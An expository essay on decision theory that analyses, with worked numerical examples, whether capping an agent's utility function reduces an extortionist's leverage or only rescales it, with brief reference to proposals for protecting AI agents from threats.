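# Does bounding utility reduce a threatener's leverage or only rescale it?

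## What leverage is and how to measure it

In extortion, a threatener says it will harm a victim unless the victim meets a demand. The threatener's leverage is the largest demand that the victim would rather meet than risk the harm. Leverage depends partly on how likely the victim thinks the harm is and how the victim values the possible outcomes. One might therefore try to protect an agent by limiting how bad any outcome can count for it. Whether this works depends on how the limit changes the agent's choices under threat.

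### Three outcomes

A threatener usually has no interest in the harm for its own sake. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a rival who will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, the rival can only waste $100 making things worse for him. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that this cost makes threats inherently implausible. Carrying out a threat is usually irrational, so the threatener has to work to make the victim believe it. The victim's credence, p, is the probability it assigns to refusal leading to the harm.

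Ellsberg modelled the encounter as a game with two choices on each side. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts this or punishes. Three outcomes are enough to analyse the victim's decision, and Tobias Baumann labels them a, b and c in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. In a, the victim complies. In b, nothing happens, either because nobody makes a threat or because the threatener backs down. In c, the victim resists and the threatener carries out the threat. This leaves out the case where the victim complies and is harmed anyway, on the assumption that compliance averts the harm. The victim prefers b to a, and a to c.

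In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays (a), he ends up with $9,000 and Alice with $11,000. If neither acts (b), both keep their $10,000. If Alice presses the button (c), Bob ends up with nothing and Alice with $9,500. Whether Bob should pay depends on how likely Alice is to press the button and how much worse it is to have nothing than to have $9,000.

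### Utility and its units

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, combines those two considerations. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should take the option with the highest total. The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

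The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the traveller makes all the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves every preference unchanged. This change of units is called a positive affine transformation. Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent with utilities of 0, 5 and 8 for no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate. Doubling the numbers or adding 5 to each makes no difference to what the agent does. The step from vanilla to chocolate is still 60% of the size of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

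A single utility figure therefore means nothing by itself. An outcome with a utility of −100 might be a catastrophe or a stubbed toe, and one can only tell by comparing the drop to −100 with some other drop. It is also meaningless to say that Bob loses a tenth of his utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that ratios of distances from zero would be meaningful only if some option had a special claim to be the zero. The ratio of one utility difference to another is meaningful, because the added constant cancels in the subtraction and the multiplier cancels in the division. A usable measure of leverage has to rest on such ratios.

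### The break-even rule

Let a, b and c now stand for the victim's utilities in the three outcomes. Paying gives a for certain. Refusing gives c with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is pc + (1 − p)b, which is the same as b − p(b − c). Paying is at least as good as refusing when

a ≥ b − p(b − c),

and rearranging gives

(b − a) / (b − c) ≤ p.

The left-hand side is the loss ratio, which is the utility lost by paying divided by the utility lost if the threatener carries out the threat. The victim does better by paying when this ratio is below p. When the two are equal, the victim is indifferent and, by convention, pays.

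The victim faces the same kind of choice as the traveller. Paying, like the trip to Bangkok, gives a certain, middling outcome, while refusing is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The loss ratio is the probability of the worst outcome at which the victim is indifferent between paying and refusing. One could find it by offering the victim a series of such choices, without writing down a utility function.

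Baumann assumes that Bob's utility is linear in money, meaning each dollar matters equally to him, so his losses can be measured in dollars. Bob has $10,000. He loses $1,000 if he pays and all $10,000 if Alice presses the button, so his loss ratio is 0.1, and he pays if he thinks the chance that she presses it is at least 0.1. If he puts that chance at 0.05, refusing leaves him with $9,500 on average, more than the $9,000 he keeps by paying. At 0.2, refusing leaves him with $8,000 on average, so he should pay.

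Alice's leverage is the largest demand D that satisfies D / 10,000 ≤ p, which is $10,000 × p. She has $500 of leverage over a Bob with a credence of 0.05 and $2,500 over a Bob with a credence of 0.25. For any victim with linear utility, leverage is p × h, where h is the threatened harm. If utility is nonlinear, this formula no longer holds, but we can still find leverage by comparing the loss ratio with p.

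### Baumann's three ratios

Baumann's framework does not include p. He uses three ratios to determine when extortion is attractive to a threatener, marking the threatener's utilities with 1 and the victim's with 2.

| Ratio | What it compares | Formula | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | what the threatener can gain against what it can lose | (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | 1,000 / 500 = 2 |
| r₂ | the victim's cost of paying against its further cost if it refuses | (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | 1,000 / 9,000 = 1/9 |
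| t | the harm done against the cost of doing it | (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | 10,000 / 500 = 20 |

His heuristic is that extortion works well only if r₁ and t are above 1 and r₂ is below 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would drop to 0.2 and the extortion would be much less plausible. If the button destroyed all of her own money, t would be 1 and Bob would have good reason not to believe her.

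The second ratio is the loss ratio in another form. Both have the cost of paying on top. Underneath, r₂ has the extra $9,000 that Bob stands to lose compared with having paid, while the loss ratio has the full $10,000 that he stands to lose compared with nothing happening. Writing L for the loss ratio,

L = r₂ / (1 + r₂).

r₂ is the break-even probability expressed as odds, so an r₂ of 1/9 corresponds to a probability of 1/10. Baumann's condition that r₂ be below 1 means that the loss ratio is below one half, or that the demand costs the victim less than half of what the threat would. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but whether the victim should pay also depends on how likely he thinks the threat is to be carried out. Baumann calls a demand for $9,000 (r₂ = 9) unreasonable, yet Bob does better to pay it if he is 95% sure that Alice will otherwise press the button. Baumann also suggests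 that Bob might pay if Alice asked for only $10 (r₂ of about 0.001), but Bob does better to refuse if he gives her threat one chance in ten thousand.

The first ratio, r₁, affects Alice's decision to threaten Bob. If she always presses the button when he refuses, the threat pays off on average only if the chance that he gives in is at least 1 / (1 + r₁). This minimum is one in three when pressing the button costs her $500 and five in six when it costs her $5,000. Bob can take this into account when he forms his credence, but r₁ does not appear in his break-even rule.

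The ratio t has a different defect for this purpose. It divides Bob's utility by Alice's, but expected utility theory supplies no common unit for two people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Doubling all of Bob's utilities changes none of his choices but raises t from 20 to 40. The example hides this problem because it measures both parties' holdings in dollars. Someone who used t to judge a proposed limit on utility could conclude that the limit had halved an agent's vulnerability when it had only halved the numbers representing the agent's utility.

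Baumann's longer *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes a variation in which the threatener's incentives change a lot while the victim's barely change. Bob now has a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat now costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (Baumann lets Bob's money go negative). That cuts r₁ from 2 to 0.4 and t from 20 to 4.4, so Alice has much less reason to make the threat. Bob's loss ratio also falls, from 0.1 to about 0.09, so if she threatens him anyway and his credence is unchanged, he should be slightly readier to pay than before. The second button helps him by making the threat less likely and less believable.

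### What the rule assumes

The loss ratio has to include everything that paying costs, including any further threats that giving in may invite. Baumann notes that meeting a $10,000 demand could cost well over $10,000 for that reason. If sending Alice $1,000 also brought Bob another $1,000 of expected losses to later extortionists, his loss ratio would be 0.2, and he would need twice the credence before payment made sense.

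Leverage is also a maximum. If Bob's credence is 0.25, he would pay up to $2,500, but Alice may not know that, and asking for more is risky. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser observes that when states coerce each other, larger demands carry a greater risk of war. How the parties settle on a figure below the maximum is a question for bargaining theory.

The rule describes a victim who weighs the outcomes of each threat separately. Baumann associates this with causal decision theory, on which an agent considers only what its present act will bring about. Such an agent gives in to a threat that is credible enough. Other decision theories also consider that the threatener may have predicted the response. If being the kind of agent that refuses makes threats less likely, refusing can be better even where the simple calculation favours giving in. A victim might also commit in advance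 never to give in, as the United States has done publicly over ransom demands from terrorists. A threatener has no leverage over a victim who reliably keeps to such a policy, whatever the victim's utility function, so bounding utility makes no difference to leverage in that case. It matters for agents who weigh threats case by case, or whose commitment to refuse might give way.

### Bounded utility

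A bounded utility function never exceeds some maximum or falls below some minimum. A cap limits how much utility an agent can gain or lose, overall or from one good.

Interest in bounded utility functions began with a puzzle about gains. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér answered in 1728 that beyond some point more money is of no further use, so twenty million coins are worth no more than ten million to a sensible man. The economist Kenneth Arrow later held that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because nothing else avoids the paradox. The encyclopedia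 adds that the usual axioms of expected utility theory already imply a bound, but its argument directly shows only that no option can have infinite utility. A function can be finite everywhere and still be unbounded. Getting a bound also requires letting the agent rank lotteries with infinitely many prizes, since an unbounded function would then allow a St. Petersburg game with infinite utility.

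Threats raise the same difficulty with losses. With linear utility, leverage is p × h, the probability the victim gives the threat times the harm, so a threatener who can name any harm can make up for a low p by naming a larger h. A victim who sees a one-in-a-million chance of a harm as bad as losing $10 billion should pay up to $10,000 to avoid it. The burden of carrying out the punishment does not obviously restrain the threatener either, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing about the Cuban missile crisis, say that a threat therefore has no apparent upper limit, though the chance of an error or accident is a reason to keep it small.

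The forum post *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes a floor on utility as a defence against threats. It describes a friendly AI that maximises an unbounded utility function, and a hostile AI that gains a great deal of leverage by threatening it with unlimited disutility. The floor would be set so low that the world would reach it only if somebody were deliberately driving utility down. Further harm below that level would not threaten the friendly AI. The post claims that this would reduce the hostile AI's leverage but not remove the threat entirely.

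Caution is justified, because a floor does not make an agent safe. Bob effectively has a floor already, since Alice cannot take more than the $10,000 he owns, but she still has leverage of $10,000 × p.

A cap's effect on leverage depends on both halves of the loss ratio, since the victim values the payment and the harm with the same function. The break-even rule gives a test, which is to find the largest demand the victim would have met without the cap and recalculate the loss ratio for that demand with the cap in place. The demand should be measured in dollars, or in whatever else the threatener collects, because the units of utility may have changed. If the ratio is now above p, the victim refuses and leverage has fallen. If it is below p, the victim would pay more than before and leverage has risen. If it still equals p, leverage against this threat is unchanged. For Bob at a credence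 of 0.1, the demand to test is $1,000. A change in his values that raised the loss ratio to 0.2 would give him some protection, and one that lowered it to 0.05 would let Alice ask for more than before. Utility functions with a floor can produce either result.

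## Check whether the cap changes preferences or only the units

Proposals to bound an agent's utility usually give a new formula whose values stay within a range, such as 0 to 1. The smaller numbers can make a threat look weaker. Before working out how much protection a cap gives, one should check whether it changes any of the agent's choices.

### Dividing by a constant

Dividing Bob's utilities of 10,000, 9,000 and 0 by 10,000 turns them into 1, 0.9 and 0. The loss from the button shrinks from 10,000 to 1, and the loss from paying shrinks by the same factor, from 1,000 to 0.1. The ratio of the second loss to the first is still 0.1, so Bob still pays if his credence is at least 0.1. At a credence of 0.25, the most he would pay is still $2,500.

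Any change of units works the same way. If each new utility is k times the old one plus m, with k positive, the loss ratio becomes

(kb + m − ka − m) / (kb + m − kc − m) = (b − a) / (b − c).

This holds for any a, b and c, so leverage stays the same for every threat at every credence. Units can matter in bargaining rules that compare one party's utility with the other's, but they don't affect the most that Bob would pay.

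### Why a finite range is not enough

Bob's utility already had a floor before anyone divided it by 10,000, and Alice still had leverage over him. If he is certain that she will press the button, he will pay everything he has.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that the utility of wealth needs no bounds if wealth itself is bounded. This is right for linear utility, since a limited amount of money can only produce a limited amount of utility. It fails for logarithmic utility, a common choice in economics, because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If Bob's utility is logarithmic and the button leaves him with nothing, refusing has an expected utility of minus infinity at any credence above zero. He would hand over all but his last cent to escape a one-in-a-billion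 chance of the harm.

A floor does change this agent's choices. If the function treats any wealth below $1 as $1, Bob's utility runs from 0 to about 9.2, and at a credence of one in a billion he would pay less than a cent. But at a credence of 0.25 he would pay up to $9,000, compared with $2,500 if his utility were linear. The floor therefore removes nearly all the leverage of an incredible threat but little of the leverage of a credible one.

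Claims that bounded agents are safe tend to concern threats that are hard to believe. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to simulate an astronomical number of suffering people if the victim refuses. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, claims that an agent with a bounded utility function cannot be exploited this way. That is true only if the bound is low enough. If the victim's utility is linear in money and it gives the stranger's story one chance in a trillion, it refuses to pay only if its bound limits any harm to the equivalent of losing less than $5 trillion. A reader objected that a very high bound is indistinguishable from no bound in practice. The author replied that their own bound was very high, above their hopes for humanity, and that they had not written the post as practical advice.

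### Whole-utility caps

A whole-utility cap replaces the agent's total utility U with f(U), where f stays within a finite range. If f is also strictly increasing, the cap preserves the agent's ranking of outcomes. For example, if Bob preferred having $9,000 to having $8,000, he still does.

Such a cap makes no difference if the victim is certain that the threatener will carry out the threat. When p = 1, refusing gives c and meeting the demand gives a, so the victim meets the demand exactly when a ≥ c. The outcome b, in which it refuses and nothing happens, has probability zero. With the cap, the victim compares f(a) with f(c), and because f is strictly increasing, f(a) ≥ f(c) exactly when a ≥ c. The cap therefore doesn't change which demands the victim meets, including the largest.

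For decisions of this sort, utilities only need to rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares them to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. Those numbers mean only that topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

If the threat is not certain to be carried out, refusing is a gamble between b and c, and the ranking of outcomes is no longer enough to determine the choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. The encyclopedia then changes the utilities to 8, 4 and 2. The ranking is the same,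 but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4.

The walker's choice has the same structure as the victim's, with carrying the umbrella corresponding to paying and getting wet to the harm. On the original utilities the loss ratio is 5/10, which is below 0.6, so the walker carries the umbrella. On the new ones it is 4/6, which is above 0.6, so the walker takes the risk. The choice changed because the middle outcome moved from halfway up the scale to a third of the way up, not because the range narrowed. Multiplying the original utilities by 0.6 and adding 2 also gives a range of 2 to 8, but it puts the umbrella at 5, so the loss ratio stays at one half and the walker still carries the umbrella.

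A whole-utility cap can therefore affect leverage when p is below 1 by moving the outcome of paying relative to the other two. It can move it in either direction. Let w be the fraction of his $10,000 that Bob has left, and compare three utility functions that all run from 0 to 1 and rank amounts of money identically:

| Bob's utility | Leverage as a share of his money | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 1 |
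|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | p | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| √w | 1 − (1 − p)² | $1,900 | $4,375 | $10,000 |
| w² | 1 − √(1 − p) | $513 | $1,340 | $10,000 |

At a credence of 0.25, the maximum Alice can get from Bob is more than three times as large with the square root as with the square. The three functions agree at certainty.

The square root is concave, meaning each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that one utility function is a concave transformation of another exactly when it gives every gamble a certainty equivalent no higher than the other does. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount the agent values as highly as the gamble. For Bob, refusing at a credence of 0.25 has a certainty equivalent of $7,500 on linear utility and $5,625 on the square root. The threat's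 leverage is what he has now minus that amount. So a concave transformation never lowers the leverage of a threat to take his money, and a convex one, under which each further dollar adds more, never raises it. Many caps are concave over one part of the range and convex over another. The theorem then gives no general verdict, and one has to calculate the loss ratio for the threat in question.

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, connects a measure of risk aversion to the premium a person would pay to insure against a risk. A threatener's leverage is much like that premium, except that the threatener also controls the danger. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′, measures how sharply utility curves at a given level of wealth. Multiplying the utility function by a constant multiplies both derivatives, so the constant cancels, and adding a constant changes neither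 derivative. If the coefficient is the same at every level of wealth before and after a cap, the cap has only changed the units. For example, linear utility still has a coefficient of zero after it is divided by 10,000, and square-root utility has a coefficient of 1/(2W) at wealth W, whatever constant multiplies it.

### Single-good caps

A single-good cap limits how much one good counts and leaves the rest of the utility function unchanged. It can change the ranking of outcomes, so it can matter even when the threat is certain.

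Suppose Alice has a different button, which injures 500 strangers and doesn't affect Bob's money. Bob minds each injury as much as losing $10, so the threatened harm, h, is as bad for him as losing $5,000. If he is sure she will otherwise press the button, he will pay up to $5,000 to stop her. A strictly increasing cap on his whole utility doesn't change that amount. Suppose instead that Bob counts injuries to strangers in full only up to a ceiling, M, of $2,000. The ceiling applies only to the injuries, and he still counts every dollar, so he will pay at most $2,000.

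The cap changes how the threatened man ranks two outcomes. In one he has $7,000 and nobody is hurt, and in the other he has $10,000 and 500 strangers are hurt. Without the cap, their utilities are 7,000 and 5,000, so he prefers to pay. With it, they are 7,000 and 8,000, so he prefers to keep his money. The cap has therefore changed the rate at which he trades money against injuries. It reduces the threatener's leverage by the same proportion at lower credences, from $1,250 to $500 at p = 0.25.

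Capping the disutility of losing money, rather than of injuries, increases the threatener's leverage. Suppose Bob counts injuries in full but treats any loss of money above $1,000 as no worse than losing $1,000. Below that cap, each dollar lost lowers his utility by one unit. At a credence of 0.25, the expected harm from refusing is 1,250 units, while paying any amount lowers his utility by at most 1,000. He would pay up to his entire $10,000, eight times what he would have paid with no cap.

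A cap on a single good also leaves the threatener free to threaten something else. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relays a reader's objection to an earlier proposal that the value of additional people should level off. The reader pointed out that this would stop a mugger who offers to create vast numbers of happy people, but not one who offers to create a single person with vast utility. Similarly, if Bob stops counting harm after 200 strangers, Alice can threaten to injure those 200 three times as badly, a harm he would value at $6,000. A cap on all harm to strangers would prevent this, but she could go back to threatening his money.

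### Clipping and smooth caps

Clipping a utility function means keeping it unchanged up to some point and making it flat beyond that. *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes a floor, which is a clip. The result for certain threats does not cover clips, because a clipped function is not strictly increasing.

Suppose we clip linear Bob's utility so that having less than $4,000 counts the same as having $4,000. He used to prefer $3,000 to nothing, but now he is indifferent between them, and between either one and any gamble over the two. His preferences among sure amounts above $4,000 stay the same.

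The button now lowers his utility by 6,000 units instead of 10,000. At a credence of 0.25 he pays up to $1,500, down from $2,500, and at 0.99 he pays up to $5,940, down from $9,900. At certainty, the most he will pay depends on what he does when indifferent. Paying $7,000 would leave him with $3,000, which he values the same as the nothing he would have if he refused. Under the convention that an indifferent victim pays, Alice can take everything, but if he refuses when indifferent, she can only get amounts below $6,000.

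Clipping also leaves the agent indifferent among outcomes below the floor. *Change utility, reduce extortion* notes that a clipped agent still has a reason to get back above the floor, but that one may also want it to prefer less terrible outcomes to more terrible ones below it. The post therefore offers a second version that restores the correct order among these outcomes. It says that a hostile AI would then aim exactly for the floor and not below it, and notes that the function behaves oddly around that point. If the threatener really gains nothing by going lower, then outcomes below the floor count as no worse than the floor itself, and the second version restores the order only among the outcomes below it.

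A smooth cap avoids the ties by approaching its limit without reaching it. The better of two outcomes always has a higher utility, even if only slightly, however extreme both are. The cap therefore preserves every strict preference, and the result for certain threats applies in full. Even a tiny slope is enough. Suppose that Bob's utility below $4,000 falls by a thousandth of a unit for each dollar lost. If he is certain that Alice will press the button, he pays the whole $10,000, as he would with no cap. At a credence of 0.99, though, he pays at most $5,944, almost exactly what he pays with the clip. Alice's leverage rises from $6,000 to $10,000 only as Bob's credence goes from about 0.9993 to 1. Few victims will be that sure of a threat, so at realistic credences a clip and a steep smooth cap with the same floor give almost the same protection.

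Logarithmic utility flattens as wealth grows but has no upper bound, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* shows that its expected change can still diverge in a St. Petersburg game. It diverges if the payouts grow as the exponential of an exponential, just as expected wealth does when payouts grow exponentially. The paper concludes that logarithmic utility is not qualitatively different from linear utility in this respect.

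Threats allow the same escalation. Suppose Bob's disutility in dollars from a harm h is ln(1 + h). If his credence in the threat is one in a million, a threatener who demands $1,000 needs ln(1 + h) to reach a billion, so h has to be about e^1,000,000,000. Nobody could inflict such a harm, but a threatener can claim to, and the threat works if Bob's credence does not fall as the claimed harm grows. If Bob's disutility is capped at M and his credence is p, no harm is large enough to make him pay when p × M is less than the demand.

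### The procedure

The check must use the same credences before and after the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exception to the usual rule about units: Richard Jeffrey's theory permits transformations that change probabilities and utilities together. On his theory, a bent utility function can represent the same preferences as a straight one if the credences change to match. A proposal that changes the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities must therefore be examined separately.

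1. Write down the utility function before the cap, U, and after it, V. Include every good that the threatener could demand or damage, since a formula for money alone will hide a single-good cap.
2. Look for a constant factor and shift. Pick two outcomes x and y that U ranks differently, and calculate k = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and m = V(x) − kU(x). If k is positive and V = kU + m for every other outcome too, the cap has changed only the units and leverage is the same. For √w in place of Bob's linear utility, the two ends of the range give k = 1/10,000 and m = 0. That predicts a utility of 0.25 for having $2,500, but the actual figure is 0.5, so this is not a change of units.
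3. If no factor and shift fit, ask whether the ranking of any two outcomes has changed, and count a new tie as a change. If the ranking has changed, the cap may alter leverage even when the threat is certain.
4. If the ranking of outcomes is intact, the cap has changed only the ranking of gambles, and it can alter leverage only when p is below 1. Whether it does so for a particular threat depends on where a, b and c now lie. Recalculate the loss ratio for the largest demand that the victim would have met under U, and compare it with p.

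## Check whether the cap limits gains or losses

A whole-utility cap can flatten the top of the agent's utility curve, the bottom, or both. Flattening the bottom limits how much a catastrophe counts. Flattening the top limits how much good fortune counts, which usually gives a threatener more leverage.

### Caps on gains

Suppose Alice again threatens to destroy all of Bob's $10,000. With linear utility he pays up to $5,000 at a credence of 0.5 and up to $1,000 at 0.1. Now give him the utility function

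u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2000),

where x is his wealth in dollars. This is 0 when he has nothing and approaches 1 as he gets richer, without reaching it. Having $2,000 gives him a utility of 0.63, and having $10,000 gives him 0.993.

Refusing has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 0.993. When p is 0.5, its certainty equivalent is $1,373, so Bob pays up to $8,627. When p is 0.1, it is $4,487, so he pays up to $5,513, more than five times what he would pay without the cap.

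This is because the money Bob hands over comes from the flat part of his utility curve, while the threatened loss also includes the steep part. Giving up his first $5,000 lowers Bob's utility by 0.075. Losing the other $5,000 as well would lower it by another 0.918, about twelve times as much. The loss ratio for a $5,000 demand is therefore 0.075/0.993, or about 0.076, down from 0.5.

Other caps on gains have the same effect. With u(x) = x/(x + 2000), which also never exceeds 1, Bob pays up to $4,000 at a credence of 0.1 and $8,571 at 0.5. If his utility is clipped, so that he counts any wealth above $4,000 as $4,000, he pays up to $6,400 at 0.1. He would also give up $6,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the harm, because he places no value on wealth above $4,000.

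A cap that only starts to bind far above the victim's wealth does little. If Bob's utility is linear up to $20,000 and flat after that, then both the payment and the harm lie on the straight part, and Alice's leverage is still p × h. With the exponential function, we can replace the 2,000 by any scale g, which gives

leverage = g × ln(1 + p(exp(h/g) − 1)).

Alice can demand more when the cap on gains is tighter. At a credence of 0.1, the threat to take $10,000 has leverage of $7,698 when g is $1,000, $1,586 when g is $10,000, and $1,005 when g is $1 million.

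### Concavity and the payment to avoid a risk

The Arrow-Pratt theorem, by which a concave transformation never lowers leverage, explains these results. Its proof is short when put in terms of threats. Let U be the victim's utility before the cap and V = f(U) its utility afterwards, where f is increasing and concave. Let D be the largest demand the victim would have met under U, so that paying D has the same utility as refusing has in expectation. Crawford uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function's values is never more than the function's value at the average. Hence

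expected V of refusing ≤ f(expected U of refusing) = f(U of paying D) = V of paying D.

The victim therefore still meets the demand D, and would meet a larger one if f is strictly concave and the threat is uncertain. If f is convex, the inequality reverses. The proof doesn't rely on money, so it covers threats of any kind of harm, as long as the cap acts on total utility.

Leverage is the expected loss, p × h, plus the extra amount someone would pay to avoid the risk, which Pratt calls the risk premium. For Bob, with the exponential cap and a credence of 0.1, the expected loss is $1,000 and the risk premium is $4,513.

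When the stakes are small, the premium is roughly half the variance of the loss times the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, which is 1/2000 for this function at every level of wealth. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 has a variance of 900, so the cap adds only about 23 cents to the $10 that Bob would pay without it. The variance grows with the square of the harm, so a cap on gains matters much more for large threats than for small ones.

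Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) studied this effect of size in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*. They expected that many people who would pay $130 to insure against a 0.1 chance of losing $1,000 would pay more than $260 to insure against the same chance of losing $2,000. They showed that with exponential functions like Bob's, doubling the loss always more than doubles the payment. At a credence of 0.1, Bob pays 13% of a threatened loss of $1,000, 30% of a loss of $5,000 and 55% of a loss of $10,000, while a linear victim pays 10% each time. Alice therefore gets about $5,500 from one threat to destroy $10,000, but only $1,501 from each of two separate threats to destroy $5,000.

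Exponential utility has no lower bound when wealth can fall below zero, so a threat to put someone in debt can work even at a tiny credence. Suppose that Alice can leave Bob $27,600 in debt, a harm of $37,600. He would then hand over all his $10,000 at a credence of one in a million. With linear utility, the harm would have to be $10 billion for him to do so at that credence.

The exponential function overstates the danger for rich victims. Zeckhauser and Keeler report Pratt's observation that many people would feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk the more they own. Under the exponential function, wealth makes no difference, so Bob would pay $5,513 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 even if he had $1 million. With x/(x + 2000), he would pay $1,009, close to the expected loss of $1,000.

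### Caps on losses

A cap on losses bends the curve the other way, so the first dollars Bob loses hurt the most and each further dollar hurts less. To compare the two caps fairly, we can turn the exponential curve around, so that it is steep at $10,000 and flattens towards zero. Bob then pays up to $209 at a credence of 0.1 and $1,373 at 0.5, compared with $1,000 and $5,000 under linear utility. He pays less because the payment falls on the steep part of the curve, while most of the threatened loss falls on the flat part.

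HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes this case, in which an agent with a convex utility function has a negative risk premium and would pay to take on a risk. In a worked example in *Insurance*, an agent's disutility from losing x dollars is x^0.8. The agent can pay $1,100 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000,000. Paying gives it a disutility of 271, compared with an expected 63 without insurance, so it declines. It would pay at most $178, less than a fifth of the expected loss.

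That function has no lower bound, since x^0.8 grows forever, so the payment in this example is lower because the curve bends. A bound matters because it forces the curve to bend somewhere, and the victim gains from the bend only if the threatened harm is large enough to reach it. Whether it is depends on the formula for the cap and on how much harm the threatener can do.

### Functions bounded at both ends

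A function with both an upper and a lower bound can raise leverage or lower it. Consider an S-shaped curve,

u(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 10,000)/2000)),

which rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at $10,000. It is convex below that point and concave above it. If Bob has $10,000 and Alice threatens to take all of it, the loss runs down the convex half. He pays up to $396 at a credence of 0.1. If he has $20,000 and she threatens to take $10,000 of it, the loss runs down the concave half and he pays up to $4,351. The utility function, the harm and the credence are the same in both cases. Only his starting point has changed.

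If a threat crosses the middle of the curve, credence can also affect whether the curve raises or lowers the most a victim will pay. Suppose Bob has $20,000, all of it under threat. At a credence of 0.1 he will pay up to $5,722, compared with $2,000 under linear utility. At 0.5 the limit is $10,000 in both cases, and at 0.9 it is $14,278, compared with $18,000. So here the S-shaped curve protects him only when his credence is above 0.5.

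Harry Markowitz proposed a function of this general type in 1952. It is bounded above and below and measures wealth as a deviation from what the person is used to, according to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis* reports that the people in his informal survey were risk averse for small losses and risk seeking for large ones. Such a victim pays more than the expected loss when the threat is small and less when it is large, so a threatener gains proportionally less by escalating. This is the reverse of what Zeckhauser and Keeler expected, and an informal survey is weak evidence for choosing between the two views.

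A function with two bounds doesn't have to be S-shaped, however. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, link being bounded at both ends to relative risk aversion (the Arrow-Pratt coefficient multiplied by wealth) that increases with wealth. The function 1 − exp(−x/2000) is an example. Its relative risk aversion is x/2000, and its values stay between 0 and 1 as long as Bob isn't in debt. This is the function that let Alice demand $5,513, so checking only that a proposed function had upper and lower bounds would not have ruled it out.

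### Threats and offers

Caps on gains do protect agents from extravagant promises. Levy (2024) notes in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* that if an agent's utility has no upper bound, then for any sure amount and any tiny probability, there is some prize large enough that the agent would rather gamble. Very few people would give up a certain $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a blank cheque, but such an agent would.

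Suppose Alice has no button and instead promises Bob a fortune in return for a payment now. With linear utility and a credence of 0.1, he hands over all $10,000 once the prize reaches $100,000. With the exponential cap on gains, the most he would pay for a chance p of unlimited wealth is −2000 × ln(1 − p), which is $211 at a credence of 0.1 and a fifth of a cent at one in a million.

A cap on losses alone has the opposite effect. Suppose Bob's utility flattens as he loses money but stays linear as he gains it. He would then pay his entire $10,000 for a one-in-ten chance of $28,000, because being left with nothing is hardly worse for him than being left with $5,000. The cap cuts Alice's leverage from $1,000 to $209, but it also makes it much cheaper for her to tempt him.

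In each row of the table, the threat is to take $10,000 from Bob, who has $10,000 in all but the last row.

| Bob's utility function | Shape over the threatened loss | Threat, p = 0.1 | Threat, p = 0.5 | Promise of unlimited wealth, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | straight | $1,000 | $5,000 | everything he has |
| Capped gains | concave | $5,513 | $8,627 | $211 |
| Capped losses | convex | $209 | $1,373 | everything he has |
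| S-shaped, Bob at the midpoint | convex | $396 | $2,162 | $446 |
| S-shaped, Bob at $20,000 | concave | $4,351 | $7,838 | $212 |

Only the S-shaped curve with Bob at its midpoint reduces both what a threat can extract and what a promise can.

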